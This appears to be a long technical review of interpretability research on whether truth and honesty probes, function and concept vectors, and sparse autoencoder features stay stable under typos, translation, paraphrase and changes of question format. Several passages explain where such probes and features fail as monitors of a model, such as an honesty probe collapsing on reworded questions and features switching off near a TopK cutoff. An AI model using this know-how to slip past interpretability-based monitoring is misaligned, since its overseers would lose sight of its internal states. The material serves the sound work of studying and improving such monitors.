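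A slope can be flat because the probe's AUC was already too low to fall much. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, since its AUC started at only 0.59. The same may be true of the linear probe on Gemma 3 4B. Its slope and standard error are both 0.00 on all four datasets, as they would be if the probe always performed at chance.

The MMLU figures also depend on which questions are used. For the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was −1.76 in the main comparison but −0.53 in a later analysis. The main comparison covered 11 subjects, including three history subjects with very long questions, whose slopes were between −1.80 and −2.04 when measured separately. The later analysis tested whether the decline was milder on questions the model answers correctly. On those questions the slope was −0.67, so the representations got worse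 at about the same rate whether or not the model knew the answer.

The decline is clear in most of the models, and because the probes were refitted, it can't come from a direction tied to the original wording. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle. For typos and stray punctuation, I think the evidence shows only that truth is harder to recover from the last token. If a typo turns "Paris" into a string that the model can't connect to the city, the model's knowledge of Paris may still be intact.

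The translation result is more worrying for truth directions, because a competent translation still states the facts clearly, but it has other possible explanations. The layer was chosen using the original English statements, and a different layer may work best for French. Machine translation can also make errors in short factual sentences, which would make some labels wrong. The French text may also have been less familiar to the model, even though perplexity didn't change. Perplexity is an average over tokens, and if French words split into more pieces, the later pieces of each word are easy to predict and lower the average.

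Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, and the closest they came was Yoda's word order. They explain that paraphrases that keep the meaning but are unusual enough are hard to generate automatically. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still cites their study as evidence that truth probes are sensitive to paraphrase. The medical questions that Mishra and colleagues rewrote are better evidence. Refitting the probe recovered the lost performance on questions in a patient's wording, but not on those in clinical shorthand. Ordinary paraphrase may therefore do little damage to the representation even where it reduces a frozen probe's performance.

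### The honesty direction that failed on paraphrases

Zolfaghari tested an honesty direction on paraphrases, and its AUC fell from nearly perfect to little better than chance. It is doubtful that rewording caused the drop, because the study has no score for the 106 held-out questions in their original wording. Other results in the study make rewording an even less likely cause.

The same kind of direction transferred well to different questions. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on MMLU questions about subjects such as biology, philosophy and mathematics. These questions share far less wording with TruthfulQA than a paraphrase does with its original, so a direction tied to the phrasing of its training questions should have failed on MMLU before it failed on paraphrases.

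New questions weren't the problem either, since AUC fell by at most 0.0192 when Zolfaghari kept all the examples of a given question on the same side of the split between training and test data. That leaves the fine-tuned models as the most likely cause. The original computing environment had been lost, so the models in the paraphrase experiment may have had a different configuration. There is no particular reason to expect a direction fitted on one pair of fine-tuned models to separate another pair.

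It is also doubtful that this was a direction for honesty, because the probe could succeed by recognising which of the two fine-tuned versions had produced an activation. To check, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe could tell those apart too, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer. The direction separating them was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, with an average cosine below 0.05, so the two signals were mostly distinct. But removing the random-data direction made the honesty probe less confident, increasing its error measure by 4 to 23%.

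The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the probe or the representation caused the failure. Scoring the 106 questions in their original wording, with the same fine-tuned models, would show whether rewording made performance worse.

### Transfer between tasks

The strongest claims against a universal truth direction come from comparing different tasks, which differ in far more than wording. Azizian and colleagues found low cosines between probes for seven tasks, and the probes generally transferred poorly from one task to another. They did transfer between three datasets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but transfer involving biology questions or mathematical word problems was poor. When the researchers forced the probes to use as few entries of the activation as possible, most pairs of tasks shared fewer than 15% of those entries.

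Their labels recorded whether the model's own answer was correct, not whether a statement given to it was true. A model can get arithmetic wrong because it miscalculated and biology wrong because it never learned the fact, and these two kinds of error may produce different activation patterns.

They then tested whether more varied training would help. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. The best weighted sum of the six separate directions also did worse than the direct probe, as did a larger network that could route each input to one of 16 specialised probes. They conclude that models have several incompatible geometries of truth.

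Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a general truth direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer, because the probe may not have found it. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. Probes failed when the model lied to agree with a user or when the prompt asked for falsehoods, but a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each.

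They also dispute the use of plain cosine similarity. Activations vary a great deal along fewer than 100 directions in their data and hardly at all along the other 8,000 or so. Two probes can disagree about the quiet directions without that affecting any classification. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

*weighted cosine = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √((w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))*

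The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) point in nearly opposite directions, with a plain cosine of −0.8. If the test activations have a variance of 1 in the first entry, 0.01 in the second, and no correlation between them, the weighted cosine is 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83, so the probes rank the test examples in much the same way.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. The probe trained on the test dataset ranks its examples almost perfectly, so any probe that correlates strongly with it must rank them well too. Still, the result shows that a low plain cosine is poor evidence for separate representations of truth, which weakens one of the two main arguments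 for separate geometries.

The success of joint training is weaker evidence for a shared concept than Ying and colleagues suggest. Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven of their tasks, and it performed almost as well as seven separate probes. But adding the separate probes together worked about as well. If each task has its own truth direction, perpendicular to the rest, their sum will work on every task even if the model has no general concept of truth. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss why their general direction failed to make a model more truthful. The transfer between their five kinds of statement is better evidence of something shared, since each of those probes was trained on only one kind.

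Their other experiment shows how a probe can miss a shared direction. They fitted a probe to all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each worked across every domain. After they had removed the directions shared by all or several domains, new probes still classified their own domain accurately but were close to chance on the others. An ordinary probe trained on one domain can use any mixture of shared and domain-specific directions, because both lower its training error.

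A probe can also fail on harder statements when the topic and format barely change. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, and it scored only 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so much of that failure was due to the first probe. Even a probe trained on equations with three operations scored only 0.59 on such equations when the prompt asked whether they were correct. That looks like a failure of the representation, but Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model itself could judge those equations. If it couldn't, it may not have formed a judgment that a probe could detect.

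If a monitor will meet unfamiliar tasks, its performance on a domain missing from the training data is what matters. More varied training data may help. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer. Azizian and colleagues had only six training tasks and tried to compensate by making the probes more cautious. They aimed to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on an unseen task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method reduced the average to 9% but recognised only 24% of the correct answers.

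## Relations between words across question formats and languages

Many tests of truth directions change the wording and the task together. Relations between words allow a cleaner comparison because a researcher can change the language or question format while keeping the relation fixed. For example, "hot" and "cold" are opposites whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice, and so are "chaud" and "froid" in French.

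Researchers usually present a relation between words through examples. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will probably write "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. The model must represent the relation somehow by the time it reaches the final arrow, but that representation may change with the format.

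### Finding the heads that affect the answer

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many prompts with examples of opposites. Then they gave the model a new word without any examples and added this average at layer 12. The model produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

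That average contains everything the prompts have in common, so they tried to isolate the part that specifies the task. They used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activations in one run with activations saved from another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher saves activations from "The Louvre is in" and inserts some of them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the inserted activations contained information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English, so the test can't show where the model represents the language.

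For in-context learning, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on clean prompts, whose examples all show the relation, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples ("hot → small, big → cold") and run the model on this corrupted prompt.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one head's output replaced by its clean average, and record how much the probability of the right answer changes.
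4. Repeat this for every head, and average the results over many prompts and relations.

The effect of a head on one prompt is therefore

*P(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, without the replacement)*

If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.10 to 0.35, the effect is 0.25. The function vector for a relation is the sum of the clean average outputs of the heads with the largest average effects. Todd and colleagues used the same 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads for every relation, but the heads' average outputs differ between relations.

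Adding the function vector worked much better than adding the whole average. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy on words without examples rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the accuracy of Llama 2 70B rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. (These figures cover only words that the model got right when it had ten proper examples.)

The vectors also worked with other wordings. On 20 templates with different prefixes and separators, they raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. With the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the vector for opposites raised accuracy from 0.3% to 67.7%. Todd and colleagues concluded that function vectors are robust to changes in context. However, in all of these tests the model had to continue the text with a word, so the vectors could still depend on the type of question.

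### Finding the heads whose outputs follow the relation

Opiełka and colleagues instead selected heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, whatever the format. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience for testing which stimuli a brain region represents as similar.

Each head's score is the Spearman rank correlation between two matrices. The first contains the cosine similarity between the head's outputs on every pair of prompts. The second, called the design matrix, has a 1 for each pair that shares a relation and a 0 for every other pair. Spearman correlation replaces the numbers in each matrix with their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks, so only the order of the similarities matters.

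Suppose there are four prompts, covering opposites and categories (such as apple → fruit) in open-ended and multiple-choice form. They make six pairs, and two imaginary heads produce these similarities:

| Pair of prompts | Design matrix | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, open and multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Categories, open and multiple-choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Opposites and categories, both open | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
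| Opposites and categories, both multiple-choice | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Opposites open, categories multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Opposites multiple-choice, categories open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Head A ranks both pairs that share a relation above all the others and scores 0.83. Head B, whose ranking depends mostly on format, scores 0.

A score of 0.83 is the highest possible in this example. The correlation can't reach 1 because the design matrix has only two values, while the similarities are all different. With many prompts, the score is approximately

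*√(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUC − 1)*

Here p is the fraction of pairs that have the same relation, and the AUC measures how well similarity separates those pairs from the others. With seven equally common relations, p is about 0.14, so even a perfect head scores only about 0.60.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, warn that Spearman's correlation favours yes-or-no designs over more detailed ones, and recommend comparing them with another rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a. This doesn't affect the choice of heads here, because every head is compared with the same design matrix and both correlations would put the heads in the same order.

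The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. It differs from a function vector only in which heads go into the sum.

### Seven relations in three formats

The same three researchers ran a larger comparison in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, using seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. In the synonym task, the model has to supply a word with a similar meaning. The experiment doesn't test whether a representation survives when a synonym replaces a word in the prompt.

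Each relation appeared in open-ended English, in open-ended French or Spanish, and in English multiple choice. Each combination had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

Function vectors grouped mainly by question format. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped by relation across all three formats, but imperfectly, since vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.55. Changing the language mattered less. In the 2025 study, function vectors from open-ended prompts still grouped by relation across two languages, and only the multiple-choice ones formed a separate cluster.

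Some of this grouping by format could come from the last token, where the researchers collected the head outputs. The multiple-choice prompts ended in an opening bracket and required a letter, while the open-ended ones ended in a colon. The researchers therefore tried multiple-choice prompts without letters, which ended in "Response:" and required the word itself. The function vectors still grouped by format, so neither the bracket nor the letters can fully explain the result.

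### What nearly perpendicular function vectors can still share

Two function vectors for the same relation can share a component even if they are nearly perpendicular. Researchers select the heads by comparing clean and corrupted prompts that have the same format, so format doesn't affect the comparison. But the function vector sums the heads' entire average outputs, which can include a lot of information about format.

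Suppose each function vector consists of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, all at right angles to one another:

- opposites, open-ended: (3, 0, 1, 0)
- categories, open-ended: (3, 0, 0, 1)
- opposites, multiple-choice: (0, 3, 1, 0)

The two open-ended vectors have a cosine of 0.9. The two vectors for opposites have a cosine of only 0.1, although their relation parts are identical. This is close to the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. Subtracting each format's average vector before computing the cosines would reveal any shared part.

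The researchers argue that if models represent concepts linearly, a shared concept should show up in the cosine similarity. In this example, it barely shows up in the plain cosine. Their patching experiments also suggest that the formats share something. In Llama 3.1 70B, they inserted head outputs from clean prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right open-ended English answer by up to 0.23 for a single head, and outputs from French prompts raised it by up to 0.41. Patching from English open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer by at most 0.02, perhaps because that answer is a letter, which depends on the order of the options as well as on the relation.

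### How much the two sets of heads overlap

The attention heads used to build the two kinds of vector lie at similar depths. The table shows how many heads rank near the top for both kinds in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, and the last column gives the number expected by chance.

| Model | In both top 5s | In both top 20s | In both top 100s | Top 100s, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
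| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The few heads that make up each vector are clearly different, but two short lists drawn at random from hundreds or thousands of heads would also share almost none. The longer lists overlap about three to seven times as much as expected by chance. A head that affects the answer is therefore more likely than an average head to follow the relation across formats, even though the best heads by one measure are not the best by the other.

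Patching between formats still found none of the top five concept-vector heads in Llama 3.1 70B, so staying within a single format does not seem to explain why patching missed them. In the 2025 study, adding French and multiple-choice prompts to the English ones left 89 of the top 100 function-vector heads unchanged.

The concept-vector heads may still influence the answer despite this result, because inserting one head's clean output into a corrupted prompt only tests whether that head can restore the answer by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an output that requires two components. Restoring either one alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so both score zero. Corrupting one component at a time in a clean prompt would find both. The equivalent test for concept-vector heads would be to corrupt their outputs in clean prompts and see whether accuracy falls.

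### The "salty" example

The researchers compared the effects of the two kinds of vector using prompts that mix two relations. Each prompt has three examples of one relation, such as opposites, and two of English-to-French translation, followed by a new word. The models usually translate the new word. The researchers then added a vector for the non-translation relation at the last token and measured how the probabilities changed.

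For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet" before any intervention. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose the most after each intervention, in percentage points.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
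| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple-choice English | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards "su" and "dou", probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet", so it captured the right relation but produced the answer in French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly pushed the model towards an opening bracket. Those prompts ended in an opening bracket, so the vector may largely represent the token it was collected from. The concept vector made "sweet" more likely in all three cases, though by less when it came from multiple-choice prompts.

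The "salty" example is a single query, tested at the layers where the vectors from open-ended English prompts worked best, but averages over 100 prompts per relation show a similar trade-off. Function vectors steered more strongly when they came from the same format as the test, and their effect often fell sharply when the formats differed, especially for multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on the format.

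The pull towards French appeared only in the two larger models, and it was almost as strong with function vectors from Spanish prompts as with those from French prompts. Function vectors therefore seem to contain a general signal for answering in a foreign language. With concept vectors, the prompt apparently determines the language of the answer. When the researchers mixed Spanish opposites with translations from Spanish into English, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish opposite, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). This is better evidence of an abstract relation than the "salty" example, because a vector for "English opposite" would have produced an English word.

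However, concept vectors seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains, but can hardly introduce one. In the 2025 study, with no examples in the prompt, function vectors for opposites achieved about 50% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B model, while concept vectors achieved 14% and 2%.

The two studies' results also differ for multiple choice. In the 2025 study, vectors of either kind had little effect on the mixed prompts when they came from multiple-choice examples. The later study chose the number of heads and the intervention strength for each model using the average effect on opposites across all three formats. It therefore did not fully fix its settings before testing mismatched formats, and this tuning might explain part of the improvement.

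### Other templates, languages and instructions

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found much less dependence on format. The study tested 12 tasks, each with eight templates, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for opposites achieved 73.8% accuracy on the template they came from and 74.4% on the others. Translation into Spanish had the largest drop on this model, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Moving between styles, such as from "The opposite of hot is" to "antonym(hot) =", made no measurable difference in any model.

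The two sets of results may not conflict. Nadaf also uses the name "function vector", but he computes his vectors by subtracting the mean residual-stream activation on prompts without examples from the mean on prompts with them. This should remove much of what the template contributes, which a sum of whole head outputs keeps. His templates were all open-ended, and each contained a word that named the task, such as "antonym" or "capital", so the vector had to strengthen a relation that the test prompt already stated, which is easier than introducing one.

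His study also gives a reason not to infer too much from the perpendicular function vectors. The task and the cosine between two templates' vectors together explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in transfer than the task alone. Many pairs of vectors had a cosine above 0.80 but transferred with less than 40% accuracy.

Translation vectors also work for languages that were absent from their examples. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) computed function vectors from English words paired with their French, German or Spanish translations, then tested them on 120 words in ten languages. On average, the correct translation moved up the model's ranking of next tokens in every language. For "password", one vector raised the Italian, French, Spanish and Russian words together in Gemma-2-2B. In each of the three models studied,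 six to eight of the top ten attention heads were the same whatever the target language.

This fits the general foreign-language signal in the "salty" experiments. But a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean the model answers correctly. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a word's rise from 10,000th place to 5,000th counts as a large improvement, although the model would still almost never produce that word. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that function vectors also transfer between languages when the task is to label emotions, although they don't fully replace examples in the prompt.

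Replacing the examples with a written instruction changes which attention heads are involved much more than changing the target language does. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) computed function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" and from examples of the same tasks. The two methods shared seven of their top 20 heads in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and four in those with 8 billion. Chance would give less than one, so the mechanisms overlap, but a monitor built from one kind of prompt could miss much of what the model does with the other.

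### The right relation with the wrong answer

In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues compared 168 open-ended prompts that a model answered correctly with 132 that it got wrong. The concept vectors could still group by the correct relation when the answers were wrong. The researchers interpret the attention heads that produce these vectors as detecting the relation in the early to middle layers, whether or not later layers produce the right word.

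We can't tell from a reading of the relation whether the model's answer is right. A model can recognise that a prompt asks for opposites without knowing the opposite of a particular word. It could also give a reasonable opposite that differs from the answer key, such as "fresh" instead of "sweet" for "salty".

The number of examples in the prompt also affects how concept vectors group. In Llama 3.1 70B, they grouped by format with one example, much as function vectors do, and began to group by relation with two. The heads' scores and the model's accuracy rose together up to about five examples and then levelled off. A test with only one example could therefore miss a stable vector that appears when more examples make the relation clearer.

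### "Previous" and "next"

Opiełka and colleagues found no stable vector for "previous" and "next". The best head scored 0.16 at telling these two relations apart across formats, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations (opposites, categories and translation). The two scores have different maximums, but the formula above converts both to AUC. The 0.75 becomes about 0.96 with three relations, and the 0.16 becomes about 0.59 with two, which is not far above chance.

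The model could still do most of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 98% of questions about the previous or next item in a familiar list, such as the days of the week. In the other two formats, the prompt showed a row of letters or words with dots and an asterisk among them, and the model had to give the letter or word just before or after the asterisk. It got 62% of these right.

These formats differ much more than an open question differs from a multiple-choice one. A model has to recall the order of the week to get from Monday to Tuesday, but it has to search the prompt to find the word after an asterisk. English uses "next" for both tasks, but they may not be rewordings of a single concept. The low score could reflect the choice of tasks as well as a lack of abstraction in the model.

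*Successor Heads* (2023) also provides evidence of a shared mechanism for familiar lists. It describes attention heads that take a number, day or month and produce the next one. Such a head could perform the same operation on each list even if lists and asterisks share no vector for "next".

The relation might also lie in how the items are arranged. If a model places the days of the week around a circle, moving to the next day is a rotation, and no single vector leads from every day to the one after it. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) looks for such structure by applying RSA to the concept directions themselves, to see whether a model arranges the concepts in two domains the same way. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only for linear representations and could have missed others.

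The paper links the missing vector to poor generalization. In one test, the model was given an alphabet and had to apply "next" to a string of letters. Its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% after two changes to the order, and zero after ten. The test used only 20 prompts per alphabet, so 35% and 10% probably mean seven and two correct answers. The decline shows that the model relies on the familiar order, but it doesn't show that a missing concept vector is the cause.

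### Selecting heads by the property under test

The researchers chose the concept-vector heads because their outputs stayed similar across formats, then reported that concept vectors are more stable across formats than function vectors. Neuroscientists call this kind of circularity "double dipping". It almost guaranteed concept vectors some advantage, since the researchers chose the function-vector heads by a different criterion.

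Chance alone can't explain scores as high as 0.75, even after a search through thousands of heads. It is not yet known whether the same heads would remain stable in a format that wasn't used to choose them. A researcher could test this by selecting heads using only the English and French prompts, then scoring those heads on multiple choice. The Spanish steering experiment is the closest existing test. It measures the model's output instead of the similarity used to pick the heads, and its vectors came from English prompts.

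The 2026 study could also have missed some heads because it looked for ones that distinguish all seven relations at once. A head that represents only opposites, but does so in every format, could get a low score. Scoring each relation separately might find more such heads. Both studies cover few models. The first used only two sizes of Llama 3.1, and the second added two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

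## Sparse autoencoder features under paraphrase

To compute a truth direction or a concept vector, researchers first choose a concept and then collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from a model's activations on ordinary text, without being given any concepts, and researchers afterwards work out what each direction seems to represent. If they label a direction "job losses" because of the texts that activate it, it should also be active on a text that reports the same job losses in different words.

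### How an SAE encodes and decodes an activation

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. For an activation *a*, it computes

*scores = E(a − b) + c*

*f = the scores, with most of them set to zero*

*rebuilt activation = D f + b*

Here *b* and *c* are lists of learned constants. Each row of the matrix *E* is a direction for reading one feature, so a feature's score is a dot product with its row plus a constant. The matching column of *D* is the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* so that the rebuilt activation is close to the original and few features are active.

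The main types of SAE differ in how they select active features. Suppose an SAE has only five features and gives the sentence "The company cut 200 jobs" these scores: 4.00 for business, 2.50 for numbers, 1.10 for job losses, 1.05 for formal tone and −0.80 for sport. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score, so the first four features are active. Its training includes a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. If every threshold were 1.08, it would keep the first three. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores and sets any negative scores among them to zero, so with k = 3 it would also keep the first three.

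JumpReLU and TopK sparse autoencoders set a feature's activation to exactly zero if its score falls even slightly below the cutoff, so a small change in wording can switch the feature off completely. A reading along a concept direction has no such cutoff and can change by any amount.

### What the labels leave out

After training, a feature is only a numbered entry in the dictionary. To label it, researchers collect texts that activate it strongly and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. They can then test the description. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) follows a procedure in which a language model reads the description and some new texts, then predicts which texts activate the feature.

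A label produced this way describes the texts that activate the feature, but it doesn't show how many similar texts don't activate it. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might activate only on harmful requests and still miss most of them. This may be one reason why, in AxBench, features chosen by their descriptions were much worse at detecting concepts than features chosen with labelled examples. Labels can also suggest distinctions that the features don't make. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five coffee-related features in one layer whose activations didn't show the finer differences that their labels suggested.

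Karne tested whether feature labels stay accurate under translation, using features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. A language model discarded features whose labels described language or form instead of content. The remaining features failed to activate on the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. The selection explains part of this gap, because every feature had to be active on the English original. But the selection didn't favor either Serbian script, and the features still failed to activate on Cyrillic text up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin text. Converting between the two scripts changes only the letters.

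Paraphrase within a language also switches off many features. Karne's overlap of 0.63 between English paraphrases had no baseline from unrelated English sentences, but a smaller experiment does. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared 30 sentences with their paraphrases and with unrelated sentences, in English and both Serbian scripts, on five Gemma models. The average overlap was 0.54 for paraphrases and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. If both texts activate the same number of features, about 70% of a sentence's features are also active on its paraphrase, and about 44% on an unrelated sentence (an overlap of J gives a share of 2J/(1 + J)). A feature that survives a paraphrase may therefore just be active on many texts.

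### Measuring the sensitivity of a feature

Overlap describes whole sets of features. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) introduced a test for individual features that works on thousands at a time. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 short snippets that activate it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more like them. They gave the model no description of the feature, so a bad label couldn't affect the result. The feature's score is the share of the new snippets that activate it.

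Most of the features tested in an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B, had high sensitivity, but a good label didn't guarantee it. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new snippets and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether poor snippets explained these failures, people compared some of the snippets that hadn't activated the feature with the original examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of these snippets indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real snippets that had activated the feature.

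Average sensitivity fell with dictionary size, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages leave out features that were too rare to supply 15 examples and features that often failed to activate on their own shortened snippets. This excluded 51% of the features sampled from the smaller dictionaries and 79% of those sampled from the larger ones.

The new snippets are also not paraphrases. In Tian and colleagues' example, the feature is active on "watermelon", and the new snippets contain that word too. A feature that responded only to that word would get a perfect score. The test therefore shows whether a feature responds reliably to more examples of the same kind, which is easier than still responding when the wording changes.

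### Rare features in TopK SAEs

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, applied the idea to actual paraphrases. For them, sensitivity is

*P(the feature is active on a paraphrase of x, given that it is active on x)*

They trained TopK SAEs on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, had GPT-4o paraphrase web texts, and checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the meaning. They call a feature rare if it is active on 0.5 to 5% of activations, medium if it is active on 5 to 50%, and common if it is active on more than 50%.

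Researchers who build a larger dictionary usually raise k as well. The table shows average sensitivity at two points along this path.

| SAE | Rare features | Medium features | Common features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 features, k = 32 | 0.650 | 0.683 | 0.998 |
| 12,288 features, k = 128 | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.956 |

Medium features lost as much stability as rare ones, which counts against Huang and colleagues' conclusion that scaling selectively harms rare features. The stability of common features is also weak evidence of robustness, because they are active on more than half of all activations and so have a good chance of being active on any paraphrase. The larger SAE had only 24 common features, compared with 2,599 rare and 511 medium ones. About three quarters of the features that were ever active were too rare for any of the three groups, and these may include many of the specialised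 features that motivate larger dictionaries.

To test whether dictionary size or k was responsible, the researchers trained SAEs with every combination of three sizes (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three values of k (32, 64 and 128). Averaged over the sizes, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Averaged over the values of k, sensitivity stayed between 0.570 and 0.589 at every size. A higher k also made the reconstructed activations more accurate, so choosing k by accuracy alone would favor less stable features.

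The direction of this effect is clearer than its size. If the dictionary's size hardly matters, the score should also have dropped by about 15 points along the path in the first table, but it dropped by only 6.5. Another table in the study lists 0.454 for what appears to be the same large SAE that scores 0.585 here.

Raising k also changes which features the average includes. At k = 32, only the 32 highest-scoring features on a text can count as active. Raising k to 128 adds features ranked 33rd to 128th, which are weaker and easier to lose. Average sensitivity could therefore fall even if no strong feature became less reliable.

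This might explain why Tian and colleagues found the opposite, that SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity at a given dictionary size. They mostly chose the snippets that activated each feature most strongly. On those snippets, the features start well above the cutoff, and allowing more features to be active only makes it easier for them to stay there. The two studies' results for dictionary size also differ, but the largest dictionary in the nine combinations was much smaller than any that Tian and colleagues tested in the Gemma Scope collection.

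### A feature just above the cutoff

In the example from the start of this section, someone might paraphrase "The company cut 200 jobs" as "The firm made 200 employees redundant". Suppose the scores change slightly:

| Feature | Original score | Paraphrase score |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| Numbers | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| Job losses | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Formal tone | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Sport | −0.80 | −0.70 |

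With k = 3, formal tone takes third place and the activation for job losses drops from 1.10 to zero. The business score falls by more, but business stays active because it was far above the cutoff, while job losses had led the next feature by only 0.05. The score for job losses falls by about 7%, so a monitor that applied a threshold of 0.9 to the score instead of the activation would still detect the job losses.

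Raising k to 4 would keep the feature in this example, but in a real dictionary it would only move the cutoff down to weaker features, whose scores tend to be closer together. Huang and colleagues found that the scores of the last feature kept and the first one dropped differed by less than 0.01 on about 10% of texts at k = 32, 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128.

They then divided the active features into eight equal groups by distance from the cutoff and measured the share of each group that became inactive after a paraphrase. The rate fell steadily from 94.1% in the nearest group to 0.6% in the farthest. These figures cover features of all frequencies, not only rare ones.

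The pattern is convincing, but the first figure may be too high. The eight drop rates imply an AUC of about 0.90 for separating lost features from surviving ones by distance from the cutoff, whereas the study reports 0.728 for this layer. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs of texts. They may therefore include every feature in the top 128, even any with negative scores that the SAE had already set to zero. The paraphrase would appear to have switched those features off, though they were never active.

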